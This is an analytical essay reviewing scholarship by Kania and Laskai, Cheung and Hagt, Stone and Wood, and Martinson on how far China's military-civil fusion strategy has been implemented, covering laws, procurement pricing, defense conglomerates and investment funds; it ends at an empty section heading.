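# How far China's military-civil fusion has been carried out: the findings of Kania and Laskai, Cheung, and Stone and Wood

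## What military-civil fusion is and what these authors claim

Military-civil fusion (MCF, in Chinese *junmin ronghe*, 军民融合) is China's national strategy for sharing technology, people, money and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. It is meant to connect the defense conglomerates with the commercial firms and civilian universities behind much of the country's work in fields such as AI and robotics. The two groups have long worked apart. The conglomerates are roughly ten large state-owned groups that build most of the weapons of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. The Party wants the military to draw on the work of the civilian firms and universities, and defense research and spending to help the civilian economy in return.

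Military-civil fusion covers more than weapons. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, two American analysts of Chinese technology policy, called the strategy "startlingly expansive" in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a policy brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They include big data, infrastructure, logistics and national defense mobilization in it. In industry, fusion usually means that private firms supply the military or develop dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, SubBlue, a maker of undersea robots, signed a partnership with an AI fusion center in Tianjin that works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In research, fusion includes defense laboratories at civilian universities, some of which also help train military personnel. Logistics and infrastructure cover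 things the military might use but not own, such as transport and data centers. Mobilization means arranging for the military to use civilian resources in a war.

### From Deng to Xi

China has pursued some version of military-civil fusion since at least the early 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping was looking for ways to make economic growth and military modernization support each other. In a sixteen-character instruction, Deng told officials to combine military and civilian activities, combine preparations for peace and for war, put military products first, and let the civilian sector support the military. Officials then called the policy civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*, 军民结合), and it remained the basic policy through the 1990s and 2000s, under Jiang Zemin and then Hu Jintao.

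Kania and Laskai judge that the results were uneven. Civilian enterprises struggled to raise the capital or build the skills defense work required, and the PLA kept buying mainly from its usual suppliers. They add that in some cases corruption and familiarity seem to have kept senior commanders loyal to state-owned groups, even where a private firm may have had a better product.

*China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, a short study by Audrey Fritz for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the first authoritative use of "fusion" as a guiding principle to Hu Jintao's report to the 2007 Party Congress. Fritz also found that the term first appears in China's Five-Year Plans in the plan for 2011–2015, which uses it four times. The plan for 2016–2020 uses it ten times. These counts show what planners wanted to stress, but they are not evidence of what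 factories and procurement offices did.

Xi Jinping then made fusion a national strategy. US officials have dated this to about 2014, while Fritz dates it to 2015, when the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, adopted fusion as official military strategy. In January 2017 the Party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, chaired by Xi, and it added the strategy to the Party constitution that October.

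Fritz takes the change of word to mark a change of policy, from a focus on defense technology to wider coordination meant to benefit the civilian side as well. Kania and Laskai also see a significant shift, but they put more weight on what stayed the same. Official English translations of Chinese documents often obscure the change by still rendering "fusion" as "civil-military integration". Chinese scholars apply the word fusion to the United States as well, and many think it has achieved more fusion than any other country. Kania had already described the Chinese strategy as partly an attempt to copy American strengths through state direction, in *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* (The Strategy Bridge).

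### The view in Washington

By 2019 senior US officials were saying that China had already achieved fusion. In *US-China Affairs*, a lecture for the Wilson Center in Washington, Vice President Pence (2019) said that Beijing had "smashed the barriers" between civilian and military technology. He added that all companies in China, including foreign and state-owned ones, "must share their technologies" with the PLA, and that "law and presidential fiat" required this.

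Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the same message to the Silicon Valley Leadership Group in January 2020. According to The Washington Times (2020), he said technology executives had to face hard questions about the security consequences of doing business in China. He told them, repeating the word "must" for emphasis, that the law would punish any Chinese firm or researcher who kept technology from the military.

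A senior official made the case at more length that March, in a background briefing for reporters that the U.S. State Department published as *The PRC's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020). The official said the strategy "eliminates the barriers" between the defense industry and the civilian economy, so that a foreign laboratory doing joint research with Chinese partners might help the PLA without knowing it. Asked for a concrete example, the official said the Chinese military had been working on a small modular reactor and had handed the project to China General Nuclear Power, which was then looking for foreign partners. But China General Nuclear Power belongs to the state, and the project moved from the military to the company, so the example is weak evidence that private firms must hand over what they invent.

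The official's answer about Huawei, the telecommunications company, is also more careful than the two speeches. The official cited two Chinese laws, on national security and national intelligence, that would require Huawei to cooperate if the government asked. This differs from the standing duty to share that Pence and Pompeo had described, because it leaves open how often the government asks.

Unlike some officials, Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, described the work as unfinished. In a 2020 talk to industry leaders, New Paradigms Forum's *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy*, he said that China "has been systematically removing" the barriers. That description is compatible with much of what critics of the official view later wrote.

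Part of the disagreement is over what the term "military-civil fusion" covers. President Trump's May 2020 proclamation suspending the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers defined the fusion strategy as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for the PLA. The State Department's public fact sheet, *The Chinese Communist Party's Military-Civil Fusion Policy*, also focused on the acquisition of foreign research and intellectual property. Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general and has little to do with the core of the Chinese policy, which is a reform of China's own defense economy.

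What counts as evidence of fusion depends on how it is defined. If fusion means diverting foreign technology, every proven theft for the PLA is an example of it, but if it means a domestic reform, a theft is almost no evidence of whether a private drone maker in Shenzhen can win a defense contract. Evidence that the domestic reform has stalled counts against Pence's claim that the barriers between the civilian and military sectors have been broken down, but it barely affects the warnings about diversion.

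### Who the authors are

Kania and Laskai published their brief on January 28, 2021, eight days after Joe Biden became president, to change how the new administration talked about fusion. Kania was an adjunct fellow at the think tank and a doctoral candidate at Harvard; Laskai was a law student at Yale and a visiting researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief counters four "myths" with four "realities". The myths are that fusion is Xi's invention, that it gives China a clear and perhaps decisive advantage, that the law obliges companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese enterprise already does. Kania and Laskai argue from existing evidence and ran no survey of their own. Their sources are public, many of them in Chinese, and include official commentary, company announcements, a law firm's account of the licensing process, and estimates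 by Chinese experts.

Tai Ming Cheung's work is older than Kania and Laskai's and examines how well a whole industrial system performs, whereas they test statements by American politicians. Cheung is a professor at the University of California, San Diego, where he directs the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation and leads a long-running project on Chinese innovation. His book *Fortifying China* studies how the country built its modern defense economy. A later chapter, *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (Cheung 2019), covers reform of the system that develops and buys China's weapons. Cheung and Eric Hagt of Johns Hopkins University address fusion directly in *China's Efforts in Civil-Military Integration* (Cheung and Hagt 2019), a paper for a symposium on defense acquisition. The Naval Postgraduate School, which trains US officers, funded the research. The slides for the talk, *Civil-Military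 Integration and the Rise of China's Techno-Security State* (Cheung and Hagt 2019), ask what China wants from integration, who takes part, how well it is likely to succeed, and what it will do for China's ambition to become a world leader in defense innovation.

Alex Stone and Peter Wood wrote *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020) for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research center of the US Air Force. Wood, according to ChinaFile's *Peter Wood*, is a program manager at BluePath Labs, a Washington consulting company, and specializes in the Chinese military and its science and technology. Stone and Wood wanted to explain to American readers what the strategy's designers mean by it, how its parts fit together, and what the designers think is going wrong. They did not set out to audit its execution, so their reports of notable progress or obstacles are a different kind of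 evidence from a count of contracts.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The literature contains at least three separate claims about fusion, and they need different evidence. People who cite these authors often take away only one message, roughly that fusion is not working.

Kania and Laskai's central claim in their CNAS brief is that China has not yet achieved fusion, which they call "primarily aspirational". They point to the record of earlier attempts, to local policies that vary despite talk of central design, and to a 2017 military commentary that placed China only at the start of a transition from "initial fusion to deep fusion". Stone and Wood also treat fusion as unfinished, though they give China more credit for what it has achieved. Cheung and Hagt begin by observing that Xi is stepping up the effort, which also implies that it is unfinished.

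To support this claim, Kania and Laskai argue that Chinese leaders give fusion attention because they worry that the reforms are too slow. That may be true, but leaders also give a lot of attention to programs that are going well, and we can't tell from speeches alone which is the case here. Kania and Laskai's stronger evidence is the record of earlier failure, though they say Xi's personal involvement and the PLA's need for commercial firms' technology could break the pattern.

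By a strict enough standard, no country has achieved military-civil fusion. Kania and Laskai describe the United States as the country with a proven record, citing the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth. But they mention that American firms complain about procurement red tape much as Chinese firms do, and that US security officials lament the distance between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. The claim that China has not achieved fusion is therefore strongest as a reply to officials who spoke as if it had.

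All three bodies of work also make a causal claim, that institutions obstruct fusion, and it is most central to Cheung's. Kania and Laskai cite *Fortifying China* when they write that the state-owned conglomerates are inefficient and protect their monopolies. They add licensing and secrecy rules and officials' distrust of firms with foreign ties. The edition they cite dates from 2013, before Xi made fusion a national strategy, so it cannot show on its own that the obstruction survived his reforms. Kania and Laskai argue that it did, writing that the current initiatives, apart from the campaign against corruption in the military, have changed few of the conditions that defeated earlier ones.

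The remaining claim, made in this form mainly by Kania and Laskai, is that most private high-tech firms do not supply the military. They report a Chinese expert estimate that 2 percent did so in 2019. They attribute the low figure partly to the obstacles and partly to firms' own choices, since commercial work often pays better and firms with customers abroad have reputations to protect. They also concede that finding no sign of a company's military work does not confirm that it does none.

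None of these claims proves or disproves the others. Fusion could be incomplete because it is new, even if no institution is obstructing it. Firms could stay out of defense work because they prefer other customers, even if nothing prevents them from taking it. And a great deal of useful fusion could happen with only a small share of firms taking part. Suppose fifty companies make the best small drones in China and the PLA buys from forty of them. Those forty would be a tiny share of the private technology sector, but the PLA would still have the drones it wanted.

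The claims also do not mean that China's military is weak. The conglomerates build warships and missiles whether or not private firms join in, and a slow, wasteful supplier can still deliver dangerous weapons. Nor is fusion harmless on this account. Kania and Laskai list drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites as fields where it had begun to succeed, and they accept that the party-state can force a company to give up a particular technology if the state wants it badly enough. In Defense One's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths*, they wrote that "the concerns are legitimate", noting that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They wanted the United States to counter that conduct through better research security, and through prosecutions where the facts supported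 them, and to stop treating every Chinese company as a likely accomplice.

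## What Chinese laws and strategists' writings show

Chinese military scholars have published a great deal about what is wrong with military-civil fusion, and Stone and Wood based their 2020 study on this literature. They found 63 books on fusion in a publishing database and used a Chinese statistical survey of 14,432 articles. They concentrated on three writers whom they judged authoritative, all from PLA institutions: Jiang Luming of the National Defense University, Yu Chuanxin of the Academy of Military Science and Zeng Li of the National University of Defense Technology.

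The selection suits a study of what the designers intend. Scholars employed by the military see the quarrels between agencies up close, but they also work for one of the parties, have reason to defend their own institutions, and avoid sensitive subjects. A scholar who wants reform has a motive to make the present look bad, the opposite of the usual bias in official publications. Readers therefore can't assume that things were either worse or better than these scholars describe.

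### Barriers between agencies

Xi complained in 2014 that mindsets, institutional barriers and vested interests were holding fusion back. The texts that Stone and Wood studied repeat this complaint and add that officials are willing to "fuse" others but do not want others to fuse them. An agency is glad to use another's laboratory or budget but much less willing to open its own. If every agency behaves this way, they can all support fusion in principle while very little of it happens.

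One policy from 2010 required more than twenty agencies to coordinate. A policy that involves so many can stall even if none of them opposes it, because each can wait for the others to move first. The texts also mention compensation that the authorities owed and did not pay, which gives those who went unpaid a good reason to hold back the next time.

Measurement was also poor. Provinces reported "fusion coefficients", figures for how far fusion had gone in their territory, but could not explain how they had arrived at them. This is a reason for caution in using Chinese official statistics on fusion. It also suggests that local officials felt pressure to show their superiors progress, whether or not they had made any.

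The more specific these admissions are, the more they prove. Once Xi had blamed mindsets and vested interests, any military scholar could safely do the same, so the general complaint only weakly confirms what he said. The twenty agencies, the unpaid compensation and the unexplained coefficients are better evidence because they go beyond the approved criticism and embarrass identifiable parts of the state. However, the 2010 policy predates both Xi's leadership and the Central Commission, so it shows which problems the Party was trying to fix but can't show whether the Party fixed them.

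### The Central Commission

The Party meant the Central Commission to deal with this problem. If twenty agencies of similar rank cannot agree, someone who outranks them has to decide, so it mattered that Xi chaired the commission. Procurement rules and the ownership of the defense conglomerates were also obstacles, but a coordinating body with enough authority could at least force the agencies responsible for them to negotiate.

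Some outside analysts thought the Commission might succeed. In a 2019 chapter on civil-military integration, published by the US National Defense University Press, Brian Lafferty reviewed the problems that had hindered earlier reforms and called the Commission a "credible new path" for resolving some of the most entrenched ones. Stone and Wood drew on this work.

It is hard to tell how much the Commission decided, because the key documents of the strategy are secret. It held four known meetings, two in 2017 and two in 2018. A body that meets twice a year can approve plans and set rules, but it can't settle everyday disputes between a ministry and a military department. Those fell to the Commission's office and to the commissions that the provinces created beneath it. The provincial commissions had to work with many of the departments whose reluctance had been the original problem.

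Stone and Wood credit China with notable progress but expect the political obstacles to last for a long time, and they warn their American readers against discounting fusion because of those obstacles. The warning is needed because readers of the many Chinese complaints in their material may decide that fusion is failing, when the complaints come from people who are trying to make it work and whose leaders have allowed them to look for faults. Their evidence of progress also has limits, since new commissions, plans and regulations help build the institutions for fusion but do not yet amount to better equipment for the PLA.

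By 2023 Kania's emphasis had moved closer to Stone and Wood's. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Kania (2023) called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and surpass the United States. Kania thought it might have the most effect in new domains such as space, cyberspace and the deep sea, and in technologies such as robotics and AI. This view is compatible with the 2021 brief, because an unfinished reform can have such effects.

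### The term goes out of public use

Anyone repeating Stone and Wood's search for recent years would need to look for more than the phrase "military-civil fusion." The Wire China reported in *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) that the phrase had become rarer in major policy documents. It also found that listed companies had begun obscuring the name of an important state-run fund that invests in makers of dual-use products.

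Ryan Martinson (2026) traces the term's disappearance in more detail in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article for The Diplomat. Xi seems to have last used the term in public in 2019. The government's annual work report mentioned fusion every year from 2014 to 2019, but not after that. The term is also absent from the Five-Year Plan outlines issued in March 2021 and March 2026, so both would add a zero to Fritz's count for CSIS of mentions in earlier plans.

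Martinson, a specialist on Chinese maritime affairs at the US Naval War College, argues that China hid the strategy rather than abandoning it. The Party constitution still listed fusion among the Party's strategies after its revision in 2022. References to the office of the Central Commission continued until at least 2022, and provincial commissions kept operating after the term had largely fallen out of use. Shandong's commission and Hainan's fusion office were still operating in 2025, and Fujian's government website still lists a fusion office. The main text of Guangdong's plan outline of January 2021 barely mentions fusion, but an appendix says the province intended to issue a separate five-year plan for its "deep development". Martinson infers that there is almost certainly a similar national plan. This is plausible, but one appendix is thin evidence for it.

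The best evidence concerns the Joint Laboratory for Maritime Military-Civil Fusion in Qingdao, which a national marine science laboratory and the PLA Navy's Submarine Academy founded in 2016 under a rear admiral. Its members have fitted underwater gliders with acoustic sensors to help find submarines. The laboratory later changed its name to the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology, and Martinson reports that it still uses civilian staff and resources for naval work. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Hainan, which operates deep-sea submersibles, also employs someone whose duties include "work related to military-civil fusion".

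These cases are strong evidence that China has not given up fusion, but they do not show that it has overcome the barriers the strategists described. A provincial office can operate for years without persuading any department to cooperate. The laboratory and the institute are state research bodies, so their work for the navy is poor evidence about private companies.

Martinson's explanation, that Beijing stopped using the term because American pressure had made using it harmful, fits the behavior of the listed companies. The timing supports it less well, because the two US measures the article cites, restrictions on students and on investment, date from May and November 2020, after Xi had apparently stopped using the term. But American officials were already attacking the strategy in speeches by 2019, so the pressure could have begun to work before the restrictions.

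Whatever the reason, the silence weakens one kind of evidence that everyone in this debate has used. Martinson gives an example of how much an official text can leave out. In July 2013 Xi spoke to the Politburo about making China a maritime power, and the state news agency Xinhua released a summary that did not mention the navy. Xiamen University then mistakenly put online the full speech, in which Xi had called for faster naval modernization. Military scholars' books differ from summaries of leaders' speeches, but they are written under the same political system, and Stone and Wood benefited from a period of relative openness. Kania and Laskai noted in 2021 that institutions working with the military were fairly easy to identify "at least for the time being", because they often advertised it, but they no longer seem so easy to identify.

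### What the law requires

Part of the American belief in a legal duty to share technology came from confusing China's state constitution with the Communist Party's. The investor Peter Thiel said that a recent amendment to China's constitution required anyone doing research in China to share it with the PLA. Kania and Laskai, in their brief for CNAS, reply that Thiel seems to have meant an October 2017 amendment to the Party constitution. That document binds only Party members, and the Party updates it every five years to reflect its current priorities. The state constitution binds everyone, at least on paper, and China has amended it only a handful of times.

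The Party text also doesn't require companies or anyone else to hand over technology. It lists fusion as one of seven strategies the Party should carry out, alongside others for education, sustainable development and rural revival. But the distinction between Party and state matters less in China than elsewhere. An executive who belongs to the Party has to take its priorities seriously, whatever the company's legal position.

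The security laws are a more serious basis for the American claim. Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 requires all citizens, enterprises and social organizations to safeguard national security. The Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law impose similarly broad obligations, and the Party's idea of national security extends to the economy, science and technology. The National Defense Law of 1997 provides for legal action against anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Kania and Laskai accept that a provision this general could, hypothetically, compel companies to take part in fusion.

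Kania and Laskai deny that these laws together amount to a system of compulsory participation. None of the laws explicitly requires a company to help develop military technology or sets up a regime for transferring it. Chinese laws tend to be deliberately vague, to leave officials room for interpretation, and the authorities often define the details in later regulations. Kania and Laskai have the stronger argument on whether companies have a standing duty to take part. Martinson still wrote in 2026 that fusion "requires" companies and researchers in China to support military development, but the article quotes Pence and Pompeo on this point and cites no Chinese statute. The vagueness of the laws also leaves companies with little protection, because a firm that received a demand from the security authorities could not safely rely on the absence of a specific clause.

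China has tried to write a law specifically for fusion. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put a "Military-Civil Fusion Promotion Law" on its agenda as early as March 2012. By the fall of 2018 it had introduced a draft called the "Military-Civil Fusion Development Law", but the draft made little progress in 2019 and 2020. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that the legislature had passed it.

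The delay is unusual for a bill of this rank. The legislature's five-year plan of 2018 placed the fusion law in Category I, the top of three tiers. Such plans need the approval of the Party's central leadership, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that tracks Chinese legislation. On average, the two congresses before the current one completed about 75 percent of their Category I projects. NPC Observer counts a project as complete once the legislature has reviewed it, even without passing it. The congress that received the fusion bill passed a fair number of other laws on defense and national security. So neither a lack of interest at the top nor a general reluctance to legislate on military matters explains the delay very well.

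Kania and Laskai suggest two reasons. The bill needed agreement among many agencies, and China's leaders may not have felt ready to write the system into law while officials were still experimenting with the rules on intellectual property and on transferring technology between military and civilian users. There may be a third reason since 2019. Companies can follow a law only if it is public, so one with "military-civil fusion" in its title would undo the effort to keep the phrase out of public view. China could still pass the same provisions under another name.

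Kania and Laskai see the missing law as an obstacle to fusion. Chinese experts often complain that fusion lacks an adequate legal basis. For example, rules that the PLA issues at a local level do not bind people outside its authority. Uncertainty over who owns the results of joint work also discourages companies from taking part. If Beijing already had the legal powers that Pence described, its experts would have had little reason to ask for a new law.

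Recent legislation has advanced most on mobilization for war. China has had a National Defense Mobilization Law since 2010. In April 2026, a draft revision went to the legislature's standing committee for a first reading, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026). Xinhua says one function of the law is to clarify the rights and obligations of citizens and organizations in mobilization.

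In August the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao described the revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law as a major overhaul (*中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换*, 2026). It reports that the revision defines mobilization for the first time, as turning "economic and social strength into defense strength", and brings advanced technology and emerging fields into the law. In the paper's view, this creates a system that extends from the army and local governments to companies and research institutes, and that keeps control of resources in peacetime so it can convert them quickly in war.

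Kania and Laskai wrote five years before this revision, so their account of the law does not cover it. Mobilization law does require companies to make resources available in an emergency, and the revision extends it further into the technology sector. But that duty is narrower than the standing duty that Pence and Pompeo described.

### Compulsion without a law

Kania and Laskai concede the most important objection to the legal argument, that the party-state can compel a company without any law. A Chinese company has far less chance than an American one of stopping such pressure in court or through the press. Under Xi, the Party has also gained quieter means of influence, such as Party committees inside technology companies and cheap finance for firms that serve its goals.

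They reply that coercion cannot build an industry, even though it can obtain an invention. Most military technologies are complex systems with tens of thousands of components made by thousands of suppliers. Officials can force one firm to surrender a design, but it is much harder to force thousands of firms to keep improving their parts and to tell the customer early when something is going wrong. The threat of coercion may even drive good suppliers away. Kania and Laskai point out that American companies can work with the Pentagon without much fear that a state-owned rival will take their technology, and that Chinese officials will struggle to offer the same assurance.

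Kania and Laskai also argue, less convincingly, that since few private companies have joined military projects, the state's coercive power must have been ineffective. That would follow if the state had tried to coerce companies on a large scale, but they themselves say that fusion policy has relied much more on incentives and on creating the conditions for cooperation. Low participation is just as consistent with officials seldom using coercion. Companies have sometimes deliberately delayed complying with government orders, but the cases in the brief involve civilian regulators asking for user data or censorship, not the PLA asking for a weapon component.

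The reply about supplier networks also leaves out some of the cases that most worried American officials. A warship depends on thousands of suppliers, but software or a chip design can be useful after one company gives in to pressure once. A fusion law makes little difference for such technology. It matters more whether the military knows what a company has and whether military engineers can use it without the company's help.

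## What studies of the defense industry as a whole show

Tai Ming Cheung studies fusion as part of the larger problem of how China's defense industry develops new technology. He treats the industry as a system in which political leadership, money, rules and organizations together determine whether it copies foreign weapons, improves on them or designs its own. On this view, a new law or commission may change little if the rest of the system stays the same.

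Cheung and Eric Hagt applied this approach to fusion in a 2019 paper and then, with much more evidence, in a 2020 report for the Naval Postgraduate School. They sort the influences on fusion into seven groups, from Xi's personal involvement to local conditions. The scheme is so broad that it can fit almost any outcome, so it proves little by itself. Its distinction between formal rules and informal habits is the most useful part. Cheung and Hagt find that China produces rules easily. One Chinese compendium covers more than 300 major regulations, standards and plans issued before 2014. The habit of dealing only with familiar state-owned suppliers has been much harder to change.

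Cheung and Hagt also rank the forms that fusion can take. At the lowest level, the civilian and defense economies are entirely separate, as they largely were in the 1960s and 1970s. The next level is conversion, in which arms factories make consumer goods. Conversion is followed by transfers of particular technologies, joint dual-use programs, and civilian companies working on defense projects. At the highest level, a single economy produces both civilian and military goods. Cheung and Hagt found that civilian companies were increasingly joining defense projects, but mostly as third- and fourth-tier suppliers, which sell components to firms two or three steps away from the company that assembles the weapon.

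Their test of deeper fusion is whether a private company has led a major weapons program, bringing together the parts and software that others supply. No private company had done so by 2020. The test is demanding, because a private firm could write indispensable software for a weapon without leading the program.

### From Beijing to the provinces

Cheung and Hagt regard the Central Commission as a real advance but are less sure how much Xi's involvement has achieved. In April 2019 they wrote that his involvement "is having a profound impact" on fusion policy, and nine months later that it "appears to be having" one.

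Much of Cheung and Hagt's evidence on what happens below the top level comes from interviews with Chinese officials, many of them from Hagt's doctoral research. A recurring problem is that SASTIND, the state agency that regulates the defense conglomerates, ranks as a deputy ministry, while most of the conglomerates rank as full ministries. The agency does control a large fund for modernizing the industry, and interviewees generally said it would have little influence without that money. The conglomerates have also gained political weight. By Cheung and Hagt's count, the Party's Central Committee had one senior figure from the defense industry in 2002 and seventeen after the 2017 congress.

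City governments rank lower still and have almost no military partners. The PLA's 2015 reforms reduced the role of its provincial commands in mobilization and procurement. Military representatives still check quality at factories, but they take no part in local economic planning. A mayor who wants to promote fusion therefore has no obvious officer to ask what the military needs.

Cheung and Hagt compare three cities. One is Mianyang, in Sichuan, where the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons is based. The central government made it the country's first designated fusion park and set up an 18-member group under a vice premier to help it. The results were modest. Local companies could not supply what the academy needed, and the academy far outranked the city. In 2015 Mianyang's Party secretary nevertheless claimed a 70 percent "degree" of fusion, calculated by dividing the output of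 the city's science park by that of the whole city. Much of that output is ordinary civilian goods. Mianyang's largest firm, Changhong, is a former defense enterprise that now does very little defense work.

Shenzhen has many of the technology companies that the PLA would like to use, but no major defense conglomerates or research institutes for them to work with. Several of its larger telecommunications and internet companies had worked on smart-city systems, which use technology similar to that in China's airborne early-warning aircraft, but did not take part in the aircraft program. New go-betweens have appeared, including a nonprofit center that brings together military experts and local firms. In its first two years, the center recommended just over ten private companies for the military's procurement network.

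Beijing has both the companies and the institutes. An industry alliance in its Zhongguancun science park has more than 600 members and takes part in hundreds of projects. Yet Cheung and Hagt found that broader collaboration with the conglomerates was modest, and two planned fusion parks never got started. They blamed much of this on competition between the city's district governments. Of the three cities, Beijing best supports the view that institutions obstruct fusion, because a shortage of suitable partners cannot explain the result there. But the three cities were chosen to represent types, so they are not a representative sample of China, and the interviews date from about 2015 to 2018.

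### How the conglomerates keep newcomers out

The barrier begins with how China divides its defense industry. In his 2019 chapter, Cheung describes six sectors, including aviation, shipbuilding and electronics, each closed to outside competition and dominated by one or two state-owned groups. When the PLA wants a new fighter, it therefore has almost no other suppliers to choose from.

The PLA usually relies on single-source procurement, buying from one chosen supplier without competing bids. Cheung found competitive bidding only for noncombat equipment such as logistics supplies. Each contract makes the next one harder for an outsider to win, because the chosen group gains experienced engineers, test results and knowledge of what the military wants. By the time the PLA needs a replacement, that group may be the only organization able to build it.

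The pricing rules also discourage newcomers. Under the system Cheung describes, the PLA pays a contractor's actual costs plus a profit of 5 percent, so a contractor that cuts its costs earns less. For example, a conglomerate that builds a radar for 100 million yuan earns 5 million, but if the same radar costs 120 million to build, it earns 6 million. The PLA then pays 126 million yuan instead of 105 million.

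An efficient private company gains little from this arrangement, because its advantage is lower costs and the formula pays less when costs are lower. The low margin also makes it hard to recover money spent on new technology. A commercial firm that can earn 15 percent from civilian customers has little reason to choose military work at 5 percent, even if no official obstructs it.

China has tried to change both the industry's structure and its pricing. In 1999 the government split the dominant corporations in two to make them compete, but the halves mostly worked in different lines of business, so they had little to compete over. The two aviation groups merged again in 2008, and the two main nuclear groups followed in 2018. A high-level meeting in 2009 concluded that the old pricing system was seriously holding back weapons development. Reformers wanted to control costs before the work was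 done instead of adding them up afterward. If the PLA agreed on 126 million yuan for the radar in advance, a company that built it for 100 million could keep the difference.

Pilot projects announced in 2014 included a move toward basing prices on the average cost across an industry. This reform depends on having competitors, because where only one company makes a product, the industry average is that company's own cost. Cheung called the pilots modest and expected fierce opposition from the defense industry.

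Stone and Wood's 2020 study, which draws on Chinese military scholars, describes the same problems. Cheung also relies partly on specialists in military procurement, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The PLA buys from the conglomerates and has an interest in blaming them for high prices. The 5 percent formula is better evidence than the complaints because its effect on incentives does not depend on who describes it.

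### Selling shares without giving up control

Ownership reform could have weakened the monopolies by bringing in investors who cared about costs. In 2007 the authorities issued procedures for outside investment in the defense industry, and the first deals followed in shipbuilding and aviation. Then the global financial crisis interrupted the program, and many companies postponed the changes they had to make before selling shares.

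Sales resumed in 2013, when SASTIND began letting companies issue shares backed by military assets. China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation raised 8.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) from ten Chinese investors that September to buy facilities for building warships. Between 2010 and the middle of 2016, the conglomerates raised about 419 billion yuan from shares and bonds. Cheung calculates that this equaled almost 9 percent of the official defense budget over the same period.

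The research institutes were harder to reform. They own some of the conglomerates' most valuable technology, but as government-affiliated institutions they could not legally become listed companies. The shipbuilder's 28 institutes reportedly produced 30 percent of its profits in 2014. In 2017 the government advanced the reform with a pilot plan for 41 institutes, and late that year the State Council, China's cabinet, told the conglomerates to expand their use of the markets.

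Progress remained slower than the conglomerates had planned. China Electronics Technology Group, for example, wanted to move 80 percent of its assets into listed companies or similar vehicles by 2020. Cheung and Hagt put the actual figure at 35 percent shortly before the deadline.

The sales did not give outsiders control. The state still owned the conglomerates outright and held an average of 51 percent of their listed companies. A private investor could help pay for a new shipyard but could not make the shipbuilder open its contracts to other firms. Cheung and Hagt suggest that the new money may even have strengthened the monopolies. If so, raising private money for defense, one of the aims of fusion, may have made another aim harder to reach.

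### What the investment funds are worth

Government investment funds are another source of money. The state puts in an initial sum to attract private investors, and the combined fund backs companies in a chosen field. In their brief for CNAS, Kania and Laskai count more than 35 funds for military-civil fusion, with planned capital of 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion). Cheung and Hagt list about fifty funds but put the total at only 261 billion yuan.

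Part of the gap may come from the difference between the money funds have raised and the amounts they hope to raise. Cheung and Hagt's list gives 30.2 billion yuan for Guohua, a large national fund, with 100 billion in brackets, apparently its target. Using the larger figure for that fund alone would add about 70 billion yuan to their total.

Announced sums like these overstate what companies receive. Cheung and Hagt cite figures showing that government investment funds of all kinds, not just those for fusion, had raised 3.7 trillion yuan by late 2018, about 30 percent of their target. By some reports, as much as 57 percent of the money raised was still uninvested. If the fusion funds raised and invested money at the same rates, only about 58 billion of the 447 billion yuan would have reached companies. This figure is only an illustration, and many of the funds were so new in 2018 that they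 had had little time to invest.

Officials chose many of the fund managers and were under pressure not to lose state assets, so the funds tended to favor mature companies, including state-owned ones, even though many of the funds were supposed to help start-ups. Local governments also often required the funds to invest locally, whether or not there were suitable companies there.

### Better weapons with little fusion

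Cheung still describes a defense industry that has changed since the 1990s from a backward copy of the Soviet system into a credible competitor. His 2022 book, *Innovate to Dominate*, is subtitled "The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State". In the 2019 chapter he cites an estimate that the navy laid down, launched or commissioned more than 60 ships and smaller craft in 2014 alone. He also cites the US Office of Naval Intelligence, which found that Chinese shipyards had moved to wholly Chinese designs, mostly with Chinese weapons and sensors, and judged a forthcoming class of cruiser comparable in many respects to the most modern Western warships.

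Weapons could improve this much without private companies because the state had other means. The defense budget grew at double-digit rates for more than two decades, until 2016. Shipyards that had depended on Russian technology learned to do without most of it. State laboratories and universities supplied research, and senior leaders stepped in when agencies could not agree. The pricing formula makes weapons more expensive (in the radar example, the PLA pays 126 million yuan instead of 105 million), but it doesn't prevent the conglomerates from building them.

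Cheung and Hagt conclude that the system has become "better and faster, but not necessarily cheaper". They estimate the conglomerates' average return on assets at 1.7 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Boeing but only 2.1 percent for Airbus. Cheung's profit figures also vary greatly with the measure used. In his 2019 chapter, he describes record profits of 120 billion yuan in 2015, while in the later report he and Hagt call profits modest, at an average of 68 billion yuan over four years. The later figure counts only the net income that reached the parent companies, which Cheung and Hagt consider more accurate.

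Waste does more harm when budgets grow slowly, and the conglomerates' strengths are less useful in fields where commercial companies lead. Cheung and Hagt take the urgency of Xi's fusion policy as a sign that the leadership sees this. They called the prospects for bringing in private companies highly uncertain. Yet Cheung had written in 2019 that the industry would probably succeed in moving from following others to original innovation. The two forecasts are compatible because the conglomerates and state laboratories could do much of the innovating themselves. Cheung also warned that the United States had a narrowing window in which to restore its military lead.

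### Other ways of measuring the system

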